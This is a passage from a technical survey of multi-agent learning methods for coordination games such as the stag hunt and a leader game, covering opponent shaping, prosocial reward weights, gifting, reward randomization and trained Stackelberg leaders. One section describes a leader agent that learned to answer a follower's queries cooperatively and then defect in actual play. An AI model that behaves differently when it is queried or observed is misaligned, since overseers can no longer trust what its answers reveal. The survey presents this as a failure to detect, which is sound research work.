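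Instead of simulating the follower's learning, the leader can calculate the follower's whole response at once. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) notes that LOLA can settle at points that are neither Nash equilibria nor Stackelberg outcomes. It replaces LOLA's look-ahead rate with the inverse of the curvature of the follower's payoff, which makes the rule's stopping points match those of the leader's problem. Garrido-Merchán derives the same derivative and describes LOLA as that derivative cut off after one follower step. The method requires the follower's payoff to curve as its own policy changes. In a two-by-two game where policies are probabilities, the payoff is linear in the follower's policy, so the curvature is zero and has no inverse.

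SaSa, short for sampling in both maximisations, uses sampling instead of derivatives. An agent using SaSa tries several random changes to its own policy. For each change, it samples several policies for its partner and assumes the partner will choose the one that gives the partner the highest payoff. The agent then moves its policy part of the way towards its own best candidate.

Levi and colleagues tested SaSa on a stag hunt that pays 10 each for joint stag, 8 for taking the hare while the partner hunts stag, 1 for hunting stag alone and 5 each for joint hare. The risk threshold is 2/3, so the follower does better hunting stag only if the leader hunts stag with a probability *s* above 2/3. A leader that commits to *s* earns 5 − 4*s* below the threshold, where the follower takes the hare, and 8 + 2*s* above it. Its payoff therefore falls from 5 to 2.33 as *s* rises to the threshold, then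 jumps to 9.33. Below the threshold, following the gradient takes the leader back to hare, but sampling a value of *s* above it reveals the higher payoff. In their self-play plots, SaSa consistently reached joint stag, while ordinary learning and exact LOLA ended at joint hare from starting points in relatively large parts of the square.

The running game would be a harder test, since only samples in the top twelfth of the range can reveal a good payoff. SaSa also pursues only its own payoff. Against an ordinary learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −0.73 per round over 100 trials, while its partner averaged −1.98. Steady mutual cooperation would have given each −1 and steady mutual defection −2, so SaSa took nearly all of the gain over mutual defection. Two agents that both act as leaders can clash, since each expects the other to follow.

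### Which correction enlarges the stag basin

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) measures how much anticipation enlarges the stag basin and which part of the update is responsible. It uses Meta-MAPG, a rule Kim and colleagues devised in 2021 for agents that have to adapt quickly. The rule simulates a chain of updates by every agent, then calculates how an agent's current policy affects its payoff at the end of the chain.

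This adds two corrections to the ordinary gradient. The *own-learning* correction accounts for how the agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the *peer-learning* correction accounts for how that policy affects the other agents' later updates. The peer-learning correction resembles LOLA's shaping term, but extends over several updates. Shcherbinin and colleagues argue that only the peer-learning correction can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because the own-learning correction is zero at an equilibrium.

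The main test ran a stag hunt from a grid of 441 pairs of starting probabilities. Ordinary gradient learners reached joint stag from 27.0% of these pairs, and Meta-MAPG learners from 42.6%. For ordinary gradient learners, a basin of 27% corresponds to a risk threshold of about 63%, so this game was much less risky than the running example.

To separate the effects of the corrections, they ran each version of the rule with the same 100 random seeds in the stag hunt and the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

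| Rule | Cooperation in the stag hunt | Cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning only | 42% | 32% |
| With both (Meta-MAPG) | 42% | 37% |

The own-learning correction made no difference without the correction for the other agent's learning. In the stag hunt, the 95% confidence intervals for 27% and 42% overlap slightly, but the difference is clearer on the grid of starting points. Meta-MAPG gained 72 starting points from which ordinary learning usually failed, mostly near the boundary between the basins, and lost none.

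Shcherbinin and colleagues also tested whether Meta-MAPG did better simply because it took larger steps. When they scaled up the ordinary learners' steps to the same average size, those learners reached joint stag from only 27.2% of starts, compared with 43.3% for Meta-MAPG, so the direction of the steps mattered more than their size. The peer-learning correction averaged 0.83 at the first update, on a scale where 1 means pointing exactly at joint stag and 0 means pointing at right angles to it.

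Raising the correction's multiplier from 0 to 5 increased the share of starts that led to joint stag from 29.8% to 62.8%. Anyone who repeats the sweep should also count how often one agent ends up hunting alone, since in the running game that failure becomes more common as the look-ahead rate rises.

A constant correction can keep the agents away from the original game's equilibria, as LOLA does in the tandem game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose *shape-then-cool*, which applies the correction until the agents enter the basin of the desired equilibrium, then fades it out and continues with ordinary gradients. They prove that the agents then converge to the equilibrium, provided they are in its basin when the fading starts and remain close to it. In a stag hunt experiment with 80 seeds, ordinary learners cooperated in 31.25% of runs, learners with a constant correction in 41.25%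 and shape-then-cool learners in 42.5%. Fading out the correction did not reduce cooperation, but it brought no clear benefit over the 2,000 steps of training.

The results with neural networks were weak. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained 25 seeds of each version on an Overcooked cooking-game task that requires two agents to coordinate, on three simple multi-agent tasks, and on another version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In Overcooked, the average final return was 4.77 with peer-learning only, 3.10 for the ordinary baseline and 2.71 for full Meta-MAPG. The median was zero for every version. One run with peer-learning only scored 117, and the other 24 averaged about 0.1. None of the 25 runs that switched the correction off at a fixed time succeeded. The methods showed no clear difference on the other tasks, and all of them collapsed to defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

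The two-action results are good evidence that anticipating a partner's learning can enlarge a basin of attraction, but not yet evidence that it works when agents first have to learn how to hunt.

### Populations of 200,000 learners

LOLA assumes that an agent will meet the partner whose next learning step it is trying to influence. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) tested what happens when agents usually don't meet the same partner again. It simulated 200,000 agents, paired them at random for a single game, let every agent update its policy and then shuffled the pairs. Each agent stored a separate score for each action and started with nearly equal probabilities of choosing each one.

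In their stag hunt, an agent receives 1 for hunting hare, nothing for hunting stag alone and *s* for hunting stag with a partner, where *s* is above 1. Populations of ordinary policy gradient learners converged on hare, while populations of LOLA learners converged on stag. In mixed populations with enough LOLA agents, the ordinary learners moved towards stag as well. An agent therefore doesn't have to benefit directly from the partner it influences. If most agents nudge whoever they meet towards stag, the average partner becomes more likely to hunt stag.

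The result depends on *s* because the risk threshold is 1/*s*. Ordinary learners at even odds turn towards stag if *s* is above 2. Each agent adjusts two scores at every step, which moves its log-odds twice as far as adjusting the log-odds directly would. With these updates, and with Bouteiller and colleagues' payoffs and look-ahead rate of 1, LOLA lowers the limit on *s* to about 1.70, which corresponds to raising the limit on the risk threshold from 50% to about 59%. A whole population at even odds would therefore turn towards stag instead of hare when *s* is between about 1.70 and 2. In the running game, where the threshold is 91.7%, the same agents at even odds would still turn towards hare, though only narrowly.

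### Choosing a rule and setting the look-ahead rate

The information available about the partner usually narrows the choice of rule first. LookAhead needs the partner's current policy and the slope of the partner's payoff. LOLA also needs the rate at which that slope changes with the agent's own policy. SOS needs the same information. In Letcher and colleagues' version, it also needs a single weight calculated from both agents' gradients, so it is easiest to use when one program trains both agents. SaSa needs no gradients, but it must be able to calculate both agents' payoffs for any pair of policies it samples.

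Some of this can be estimated. Foerster and colleagues replace exact derivatives with averages over sampled episodes, and when the partner's policy is hidden, they fit a model of it to the partner's observed actions. Their estimate of the shaping term still uses the partner's rewards. If those are hidden too, M-FOS is an alternative. Levi and colleagues describe it as learning from experience which policy to play next, without an explicit model of the partner. It needs many complete learning runs against the partner, with a reset after each. This is practical in simulation but rarely with a deployed agent.

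If the target outcome is an equilibrium, like joint stag, a temporary correction is enough, and shape-then-cool is a sensible default. If it is not an equilibrium, like (U, R), the learner has to keep anticipating the other agent, and SOS works against the goal.

The look-ahead rate α can't be copied from one paper to another. The shaping term multiplies two payoff differences while the ordinary gradient contains only one, so multiplying every payoff by ten divides the necessary α by ten. The necessary α also depends on how the policy is represented, and changes by a factor of 16 in both running games when the two actions are equally likely. Published values vary accordingly. Letcher and colleagues used 0.1 in the tandem game and 1 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, while Levi and colleagues used 25 for exact LOLA in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each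 wants the other to swerve.

For a two-action game, a builder can choose α before training:

1. Write down both agents' full slopes, using the same policy representation and the same version of the rule as the program.
2. Find the values of α at which the slopes turn towards the desired outcome from the expected starting policies.
3. Check the slopes in all four cells of the payoff table, and reject any α that makes a bad cell stable.

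In the running stag hunt example with probabilities, no α passes both checks for two LOLA agents that start at even odds. They need an α above 0.139 to turn towards stag, but lone hunting already becomes stable at 0.061. The builder could keep the two starting policies nearly equal, leave out the LookAhead correction or let only one agent anticipate. In larger games the slopes are too complicated to write down, so the builder has to sweep α upwards from small values and record every outcome, including the mismatched ones.

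During training, the most direct warning is that the partner doesn't take the predicted step. In the lone-hunting failure at α = 0.2, the hunter predicts that its partner has a slope of +1 towards stag, but the real slope is −20.6. Logging both numbers would reveal the mistake at once. Another warning is that an agent's payoff settles below what it could guarantee itself. A hunter can always get at least 1 by taking the hare, so one that stays at −10 is relying on a response that its partner isn't making.

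## Changing the rewards or data the agents learn from

A builder who can't predict a partner's next update can change the rewards instead of the learning rule. The agents learn in the altered game using ordinary gradients, and the builder then restores the original rewards. Joint stag should persist after that because it is an equilibrium of the original game, but (U, R) should not, because it isn't one.

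### Counting the partner's payoff

The simplest change makes an agent care about its partner. An agent with a *preference weight* c maximises its own payoff plus c times its partner's, and it is *prosocial* if c is above zero. (From here on, c means this weight, not the payoff for hunting stag alone.)

With c = 1 in the running stag hunt, joint stag is worth 8 to a prosocial hunter and joint hare is worth 2. Hunting alone is worth −7 instead of −10, because the partner's 3 now counts. Deserting the partner changes even more: taking the hare while the partner hunts stag is worth −7 instead of 3. For any c, the row player's slope towards stag is

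12(1 + c)*y* − (11 − 2c),

so the risk threshold is (11 − 2c)/(12(1 + c)). At c = 1 that is 9/24, or 3/8. The last two columns below show how many evenly spread starting policies lead to joint stag when gradient learners take small steps.

| Preference weight c | Risk threshold of a prosocial hunter | Stag share, one prosocial | Stag share, both prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
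| 0.25 | 70% | 8% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 16% | 40% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 33% | 72% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 57% | 92% |
| Above 5.5 | None | 100% | 100% |

If only the row player has c = 1, its slope is 24*y* − 9 and the column player's is still 12*x* − 11. The prosocial row player responds twice as strongly to its partner as the column player does, which tilts the boundary between the basins to the line *x* − 11/12 = −√2(*y* − 3/8).

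When both hunters start out about equally likely to choose stag or hare, two prosocial hunters must each give the other's payoff a weight above 0.625 to end up hunting stag together. If only one hunter is prosocial, its weight must be above 1.64. A weight of 1, which counts the partner's payoff as much as one's own, is therefore enough when both hunters use it but not when only one does.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in any stag hunt like this one, making either player more prosocial enlarges the stag basin, and that beyond some level one prosocial player is enough to make joint stag the only outcome. They weight the partner's payoff by α and the agent's own by 1 − α, so their "fully prosocial" setting, α = 0.5, corresponds to c = 1. (This α is not the look-ahead rate.) In the running game, the threshold is (11 − 13α)/12, which reaches zero at α = 11/13, or c = 5.5. Above that value,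 a hunter prefers stag even if its partner never hunts.

They conclude that a designer who controls one agent, and cares only about that agent's payoff, may still gain by making it prosocial. This holds in the running game. With evenly spread starts, two ordinary agents earn 1.04 each on average, while a pair with one prosocial member at c = 1 earns 1.99 each. If both agents are prosocial, each earns 3.16. Neither owner has a reason to avoid making their agent prosocial, unlike the owners choosing between SOS and LOLA in the tandem game.

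In Peysakhovich and Lerer's matrix experiments, the reward was 2 for hunting stag together and always 1 for hunting hare, while the loss from hunting stag alone varied. Having one prosocial agent helped almost as much as having two. The gap between one and two is much wider in the table above, and they caution that the improvement depends on the payoffs and the learning rule.

Larger groups are harder to coordinate. In a test with five agents on a star network, where one central agent plays a stag hunt with each of the others, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased joint hunting. When every agent was linked to every other, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

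Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs on grid games and on a version of the video game Pong. Prosocial pairs generally did better, but the benefit of a single prosocial agent varied. In Harvest, picking a young plant gives the picker a reward of 1, while waiting until it matures gives both agents 2. One prosocial agent helped there, because an agent moving at random often finds mature plants, and its partner quickly learns that waiting brings more reward.

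Making one agent prosocial helped little in their grid stag hunt. The stag followed the nearest agent, so early encounters usually involved only one agent, and even a prosocial agent learned to avoid it. When they made the stag run from the agents, the agents never learned to hunt it, because two agents that are still exploring rarely step on it at the same time. As with the wandering stag in Yasir and colleagues' experiments, a more cooperative attitude toward the partner doesn't teach an agent how to catch the stag.

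Prosociality also makes learning noisier, since the partner's reward adds variation that the agent may barely influence. A prosocial agent can also be exploited. At c = 1, a hunter facing a partner that always takes the hare has a slope of −9 and gives up on stag, but with c above 5.5 it keeps hunting alone and losing 10. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly weight the two rewards equally because an agent that does so accepts a loss only when the pair's total reward rises.

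In the leader game, the outcome depends on which player is prosocial. If both have c = 1, the column player prefers R whatever the row player does, the row player then prefers U, and every starting point leads to (U, R). If only the row player is prosocial, half of the starting points lead to (U, R) and half to (D, L). If only the column player is prosocial, the row player keeps playing D and the column player responds with R, which gives the row player 4 and the column player nothing.

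When the builder removes the weights, the leader game returns to (D, L). The hunters stay at joint stag only if their average probability of hunting stag is above 11/12 by then. If the builder removes the weights as soon as both hunters' probabilities pass 3/8, the pair will end up hunting hare.

### Learning how much to care

Choosing c by hand requires knowing the game. Qiao and colleagues let the agents learn it with *preference-based opponent shaping* (PBOS), which repeats four steps:

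1. Each agent adds c times its partner's loss to its own, using its current weight.
2. Both policies take an SOS step on these altered losses.
3. Each agent looks at how the two weights have changed recently and estimates *K*, the change in its partner's weight for each unit of change in its own. Recent changes count more.
4. Each agent adjusts its weight with a smaller step size, for example 0.01 where the policies use 0.1.

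In the fourth step, an agent's weight rises if the policy change it wants would also help its partner. The weight also rises with the benefit the agent would get from a kinder partner, multiplied by *K*. An agent therefore becomes more generous when its interests align with its partner's or when its generosity seems to be returned.

Qiao and colleagues ran three established rules 100 times on both running games: LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent (CGD), which was designed for two-player competitive games. They did the same with PBOS and a version of it with both weights fixed at 1.

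| Method | Leader game, row and column payoffs | Stag hunt, payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| PBOS | 3.00, 2.00 | 3.99 |
| Fixed weights of 1 | 3.00, 2.00 | 3.89 |
| LOLA | 2.02, 0.97 | 0.90 |
| SOS | 2.02, 0.97 | 0.90 |
| CGD | 2.02, 0.98 | 0.90 |

The payoffs of 3 and 2 have the highest total in the leader game, and they are also what the players get if the row player commits to U. The row player could do better as a leader with a mixed commitment, the best of which would give it 3.67 and the column player 0.67. PBOS gets its result by giving the two agents similar goals, so neither has to lead. Fixed weights of 1 do just as well.

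In the stag hunt, PBOS learned weights of about 9.25, well above the 5.5 at which hunting stag becomes the better choice against any partner. At that weight, an agent values hunting stag alone at about 17.8 and both agents choosing hare at only 10.3, so the rewards the agents learn from no longer form a stag hunt.

The average of 3.99 probably depends partly on starting with weights above zero, so the starting weights matter to anyone repeating the experiment. Two hunters who are each equally likely to choose stag or hare need weights above 0.625 to turn towards stag, but PBOS deliberately changes the policies much faster than the weights. When both choose hare, its formula would push weights of zero down. A pair that starts at even odds with both weights at zero should therefore get stuck at hare.

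PBOS also requires each agent to know its partner's loss function and gradients, and it relies on the partner having a weight that responds. When Qiao and colleagues paired a PBOS agent with a LOLA, SOS or CGD agent in the stag hunt, the PBOS agent's weight became negative and both agents settled on hare. This protects the PBOS agent from hunting stag alone, but it also means that one owner can't reach stag by adopting PBOS unilaterally. In the tandem game, a LOLA partner exploited the PBOS agent. Qiao and colleagues tested these mixed pairs only in games with symmetrical losses, which excludes the leader game.

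On thousands of unfamiliar games with random payoff tables, PBOS pairs averaged a joint payoff of about 2.84, compared with about 2.57 for the baseline methods. The best possible value was about 3.5, so PBOS closed between a quarter and a third of the gap.

A useful weight on the other player's reward can be negative. Qiao and colleagues tested a game in which a proposer offers to split ten dollars either evenly or with eight for itself and two for the responder. The responder can reject the unequal offer, which leaves both with nothing. With weights fixed at 1 for the proposer and −1 for the responder, the players ended with five dollars each. A responder with that weight prefers both players getting nothing to getting two dollars while the proposer gets eight, so the weight works like a commitment to reject the unequal offer.

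### Letting agents give rewards away

Prosocial training changes an agent's objective, which separate owners may not allow. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) keeps the agents selfish but lets each one give a fixed amount of its reward to the other, in addition to choosing stag or hare.

In a one-shot game, an agent that gives a gift is always worse off than if it had chosen the same action without giving. Wang and colleagues prove that, as a result, no pure equilibrium includes a gift, and the game with gifts has the same pure equilibria as the original. Gifts can affect learning and then disappear, so the builder doesn't have to restore the original rewards.

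The experiments used pairs of deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, trained from 1,024 random starts per game. Agents could give each other a reward of 10. The riskiest stag hunt has the same threshold as the running game, but its payoffs are 2 for hunting stag together, −10 for hunting stag alone and 1 for hunting hare.

| Game | Risk threshold | Joint stag, no gifts | Joint stag, gifts allowed |
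|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk stag hunt | 91.7% | 0% | 19.0% |
| Medium-risk stag hunt | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Low-risk stag hunt | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Assurance game | 33.3% | 56.8% | 63.3% |

The improvement is large where ordinary learning fails completely, but four pairs in five still end up hunting hare. Gifts slightly reduced success in the low-risk game, although the small difference could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder. In fully connected groups playing the medium-risk game, gifts raised success from 7.8% to 12.1% with three agents and from 5.1% to 7.4% with four.

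Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts making hunting less risky for the recipient. But in a one-shot game, the recipient gets the gift whether it chooses stag or hare, so the difference between its two payoffs stays the same and this can't be the direct cause. The effect must come through the learning process. Giving away 10 lowers an agent's reward so much that not giving looks good by comparison, and an agent that happens to be hunting when it stops giving may learn to value hunting too. That would also explain why they found that riskier games needed larger gifts.

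The two owners don't have to share reward functions, but somebody must add the gift actions to the environment. An agent that never gives can keep whatever its partner gives while the partner is still learning. In a one-shot game, this risk to the partner is temporary. In repeated games, an agent can make its behaviour depend on receiving gifts, and new equilibria may appear. Gifting doesn't help in the one-shot leader game, because the only pure equilibrium is still (D, L), with neither agent giving.

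### Training on random rewards

Tang and colleagues use *reward randomization* to try many changes to the rewards, since a builder may not know which one will help. They draw *N* random payoff tables, train a pair of gradient learners on each, and score every pair on the original game. The best pair then continues training on the original rewards.

Their Theorem 2 covers tables whose four payoffs are each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, with initial policies also drawn uniformly. For any original stag hunt, the probability that at least one pair learns joint stag across *N* such tables is at least 1 − 0.6^*N*, or at least 40% for a single table.

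The basin calculation gives a slightly lower rate of 37.5%. In a quarter of the random tables, stag is better whatever the partner does, so every start leads to joint stag. Another quarter have two equilibria, one where both players choose stag and one where both choose hare, and on average half of the starts lead to stag. The other half of the tables never lead to joint stag. At that rate, seven tables are enough for a better than 95% chance of success, while the running game's own payoffs require 215 restarts.

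The success rate doesn't depend on how risky the original game is, because that game's payoffs only matter after the pair has been trained. By then the best pair already hunts stag, and gradients from the original game keep it hunting stag.

Grid games have too many possible reward functions to sample freely, so Tang and colleagues describe the reward as a weighted sum of a few events and randomize the weights. In Monster-Hunt, they vary the weights for catching the monster together, eating an apple and meeting the monster alone. Setting the last two weights to zero removes the safe alternative and the penalty for a failed hunt.

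Some pairs trained this way learned to wait together in one cell for the monster. After further training on the original rewards, the method always found a better strategy, in which the agents meet first and then chase the monster together. The method outperformed six alternatives, including training both agents on their shared reward, so a shared reward alone was not enough to solve this game.

In the standard version of Agar.io, the best pair of agents trained on random rewards hunted together 2.2 times per episode and earned a reward of 3.8. After more training on the original rewards, the pair hunted together 2.0 times per episode but earned 4.3, because it balanced joint and solo hunting better. Training a population of ordinary learners also gave a reward of 3.8.

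The difference was larger in a version where losing mass to the other agent carried no penalty. The final pair earned 8.9 in that version, compared with 3.3 for the population of ordinary learners. Some pairs learned to take turns sacrificing part of themselves so the other could eat it and collect a bonus. All these experiments used three random seeds.

If a network also estimates future rewards, its estimates still reflect the altered game when the original rewards are restored. Tang and colleagues therefore first retrain those estimates on the original rewards with the policy frozen, then let the policy change again.

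Reward randomization requires one developer to train both agents over many training runs, and it doesn't guarantee that a stranger will cooperate. Tang and colleagues therefore used the varied strategies it produced as training partners for an adaptive agent. They tested this agent in Agar.io by switching its partner halfway through an episode. After a switch from a cooperative to a competitive partner, it earned 0.7, compared with −0.2 for an agent trained only to cooperate. After the reverse switch, it earned 2.5, compared with 3.6 for the agent trained only to cooperate. The adaptive agent needs time to observe its partner, so this approach can't work in a game played only once.

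In the leader game, training on random rewards can produce a pair of agents that plays (U, R), and choosing the pair with the highest combined reward would select it. Training that pair further on the original rewards would lead it back to (D, L), so a builder who wants to keep (U, R) would have to freeze the row player's policy.

### Changing attitudes to risk

An agent can also keep its own rewards but weigh good and bad outcomes differently. The *entropic risk measure* replaces an action's average payoff with −(1/τ) times the logarithm of the average of e^(−τ × payoff). A positive τ puts more weight on bad outcomes, and a negative τ puts more weight on good ones. In the running stag hunt example, τ = −1 lowers the risk threshold from 91.7% to 7.3%, while τ = 1 raises it above 99.999%.

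*Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu and Fang, 2023) uses a different formula to make agents risk-seeking. The agents estimate the whole distribution of returns for each action and add a bonus that emphasises its upper end. The bonus affects which actions they try but does not change the rewards. It shrinks during training, so the final policy has to perform well under the original rewards.

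They tested this on ten rounds of a stag hunt with the same 91.7% threshold as the running game, using five random seeds. Their agents learned to hunt stag together in every round, which LOLA and the other methods they compared didn't do reliably. The risk-seeking agents didn't need to know each other's rewards. (Liu and Fang's formula for ordinary learners gives a stag share of 1/144 in the running game, half the true figure, because it counts only the starts where both hunters are above the threshold.)

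An optimistic agent does badly when its partner never cooperates. A trained agent that couldn't adapt kept hunting alone and scored −100 over the ten rounds. Liu and Fang's full method also trains the agent to predict its partner's actions and keeps updating those predictions after training, which raised the score to 0.65. One failed hunt followed by nine hares would give −1, so the agent must have recognised the defector almost immediately. Against a cooperative partner, both versions scored the maximum of 20.

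Risk aversion has the opposite drawback. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid where agents collect resources before they meet. Agents received 4 each for hunting stag together, 2 for hunting hare and nothing for hunting stag alone, so stag had the higher expected reward if the partner was more than 50% likely to hunt it too. Strongly risk-averse agents settled on hare, with team returns near 20, while the least risk-averse hunted stag and reached about 60.

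Gonzales and colleagues then made the partner sometimes ignore its trained policy and repeat a fixed action. The risk-averse agents kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But these changes are relative to each pair's own starting return, so a team that starts at 60 can lose almost two thirds and still earn more than one that stays at 20. The risk-averse agents do better only if partners are unreliable enough to push the stag hunters' return below theirs.

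Their Overcooked experiments support some risk aversion more strongly, since it reduced performance only slightly during ordinary training. When the partner repeated a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%. A larger τ means more risk aversion in the paper's definitions but less in its experiments, which matters for anyone reusing the settings.

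### Learning an existing convention from samples

When an agent joins a group that already has a way of coordinating, the equilibrium with the highest payoff may be the wrong goal, since an agent that hunts stag among hare hunters gets −10. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018), agents train by self-play on their usual rewards but also get credit for matching a few recorded actions from the group. This made them much more likely to learn the group's convention in traffic, communication and team coordination games.

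The running stag hunt shows how strong the imitation has to be. Suppose the recorded hunters always choose stag, and each agent's objective includes λ times the logarithm of its own probability of doing so. The row player's slope becomes

12*y* − 11 + λ/*x*.

Two hunters who each start with a 50% chance of choosing stag move towards stag if λ is above 2.5, and above about 2.52 they reach joint stag from any starting probabilities. With λ = 1, two hunters who start with the same probability of choosing stag still need that probability to be above 81%, compared with 91.7% without the samples. Once they reach joint stag, the builder can remove the imitation term and they will stay there. If the recorded group hunts hare, the same term pushes the agents towards hare, which a newcomer to that group needs to learn.

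The group doesn't have to change its training or reveal its rewards, but the samples must be representative. Someone who can tamper with the samples can choose which convention the newcomer learns.

In the leader game, training the row player to imitate recordings of one that always chooses U can keep it close to that choice. If the imitation term has a weight λ between 1/3 and 1, the row player settles on playing D with probability 1 − λ, which is low enough for the column player to keep choosing R. At λ = 0.4, the row player plays D 60% of the time and earns 3.6. The imitation term acts as a commitment to a mixed strategy, but the row player goes back to D if the term is removed from the objective.

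## Giving one agent the lead

Imitation can keep the row player close to U, but it requires recordings of a player that always chooses U. A developer who controls the training can instead let one agent learn which policy to commit to, by scoring each policy it tries only after the other agent has fully adapted.

### Scoring a commitment after the follower adapts

The procedure is a loop inside a loop:

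1. Freeze a trial policy for the leader.
2. Train a fresh follower against it until the follower's response stops changing.
3. Let the two play, and record the leader's payoff as the score of the trial policy.
4. Change the trial policy in a way that raises the score, and return to step 1.

The leader's update has to include the change in the follower's response. Skipping the inner loop, training both agents at once and giving the leader a much smaller step size keeps the follower close to fully adapted, but leaves that change out of the leader's update. The row player's ordinary slope towards D is 1 whatever the column player does, so a smaller step size only slows its move to D. A row player that starts with a 10% probability of D reaches certain D in nine steps with a step size of 0.1, and in 900 steps with a step size of 0.001.

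Scoring after the follower adapts does include that change, but the gradient can still fail to reflect it. Let *p* again be the row player's probability of D. Against a follower that best-responds perfectly, the leader's score is 3 + *p* below *p* = 2/3 and 1 + *p* above it. The score rises with *p* on both sides of 2/3 but drops by 2 at that point. A leader that starts at 0.8 and follows the slope climbs to *p* = 1, the ordinary equilibrium, and gets 2. One that starts at 0.5 with a step size of 0.1 moves to 0.6, then 0.7, and also continues to *p* = 1, unless its program rejects steps that lower the score.

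A leader can find the drop with a wider search, in which it scores two commitments, *p* − *w* and *p* + *w*, and moves towards the better one. With *w* = 0.1, a leader that starts below about 0.77 settles near 0.57 and scores 3.57. If it starts higher, both commitments lie above the drop and it climbs to D. With *w* = 0.4, it avoids D from every start but settles near 0.27. Starting with a large *w* and then shrinking it brings the leader close to 2/3 from any start.

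The builder can also smooth the follower's response by having it play L with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(3*p* − 2))), where β sets how sharply it responds. At β = 2, an action whose payoff is higher by 1 is 7.4 times as likely to be played. This gives the leader's score a useful slope near *p* = 2/3.

| β | Starting values of *p* that work | Where the leader settles | Its payoff there against a perfect follower |
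|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 0.28 | 3.28 |
| 5 | Below 0.89 | 0.44 | 3.44 |
| 20 | Below 0.75 | 0.59 | 3.59 |

When β is low, the follower responds less sharply to differences in payoff. This makes it easier to lead, but the leader learns to give away more than it needs to. Starting β at 2 and raising it gradually keeps the follower easy to lead early in training and avoids the excess concessions later.

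### Followers that query the leader

Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023), in *Oracles & Followers*, turned this loop into a general method for games with many moves. The follower is an *oracle*, meaning any procedure that takes the leader's policy and returns a response. Their main construction needs an oracle that learns about the leader only through queries, each of which presents a situation and records what the leader does. In each training episode, the leader first answers the queries without reward, then plays the game for reward against the resulting follower. Because the answers are actions in the same episode, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can credit them with the follower's response.

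The leader game shows this with a single query. The follower sees one action and plays its best response, which is L after D and R after U. The leader then draws a fresh action for the game. The follower plays L with probability *p*, so the leader's average score is 3 + *p* − 2*p* = 3 − *p*. The slope is −1, which points towards U from every start. If the program updates the leader only on the move it plays for reward, the slope is +1 and points back to D. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stackelberg POMDP* that gradients which ignore the queries can lower the leader's payoff on average.

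A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a single agent acting on incomplete information. The method treats the follower's whole learning process as part of the leader's environment, so only the leader has to be trained. The best policy in that environment is the best commitment against that particular learning process, provided the leader answers queries exactly as it would act in the game.

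A leader that can tell the queries from actual play will learn to answer with one strategy and play another. In the leader game, it would answer U, then play D and score 4. Gerstgrasser and Parkes produced this failure in the iterated prisoner's dilemma by giving the leader one extra bit of observation, which switched from 0 to 1 when the queries ended. The leader learned to answer the queries like a tit-for-tat player and then defected in every round. A step counter among the observations can reveal the same information. In the leader game, the best score for a leader that plays the strategy it answered with is 3.67, so anything higher points to a bug of this kind.

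Two other shortcuts caused trouble in their tests, which used a game where two people want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. Keeping the follower's old policy between trials, to save time, could leave both agents at the restaurant the follower preferred. Counting the leader's rewards while the follower was still learning kept the leader from reliably finding its best commitment when the follower was slow to learn its response to that commitment. The same problem arises in the leader game. If the follower starts at R, a leader that commits to D gets 4 per round until the follower switches to L, and 2 afterwards. If the follower plays R in more than half of the scored rounds, D looks better than U. A leader may have good reason to value those early rounds, but then it is solving a different problem.

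Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that Q-learning and policy gradients can both fail when the follower's best response is computed directly and inserted into the game, with no queries in the leader's episode. A leader that plays tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma depends on its threat to punish defection, but a follower that best-responds at once never defects. Without exploration, the leader never reaches the situation where it would punish, so it can't learn what the threat is worth. In their counterexample, the leader does get there by exploring, but it learns the wrong lesson. Evolution strategies avoided this problem because they compare whole policies by their final scores.

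Training a follower from scratch for every trial takes many steps, so Gerstgrasser and Parkes trained one *meta-follower* in advance against random leaders. It receives the leader's answers to a fixed list of questions and bases its response on them. In ten-round versions of 12 two-action games, where each agent remembered only the previous round, five questions covered every possible situation. The leader reached the best possible payoff or came very close in about 50,000 steps, including the follower's training. A version that retrained a Q-learning follower each time needed at least 500,000 steps, and on most of the harder games it was still well short of the best payoff after 2 million. Published results for Good Shepherd, which simulates many follower updates, show similar payoffs at the end of training, after 1.28 billion steps. That comparison is weaker because the results don't show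 how early training could have stopped.

### What trained leaders have achieved

In the 2026 experiments, one leader learned rules for allocating a single item between two buyers. One buyer values the item at 1 one time in five and at 0.2 otherwise. The other values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. If a seller offers prices to one buyer after the other, the item is worth at most 0.380 on average to whoever gets it. The leader could first let each buyer send one of two messages, and the buyers learned which messages served them best. In all 25 runs, the leader found rules that achieved 0.440, the highest value possible. With five or six possible values per buyer, no run ended at the maximum, but the best policies found during the runs beat the best rule without messages on average.

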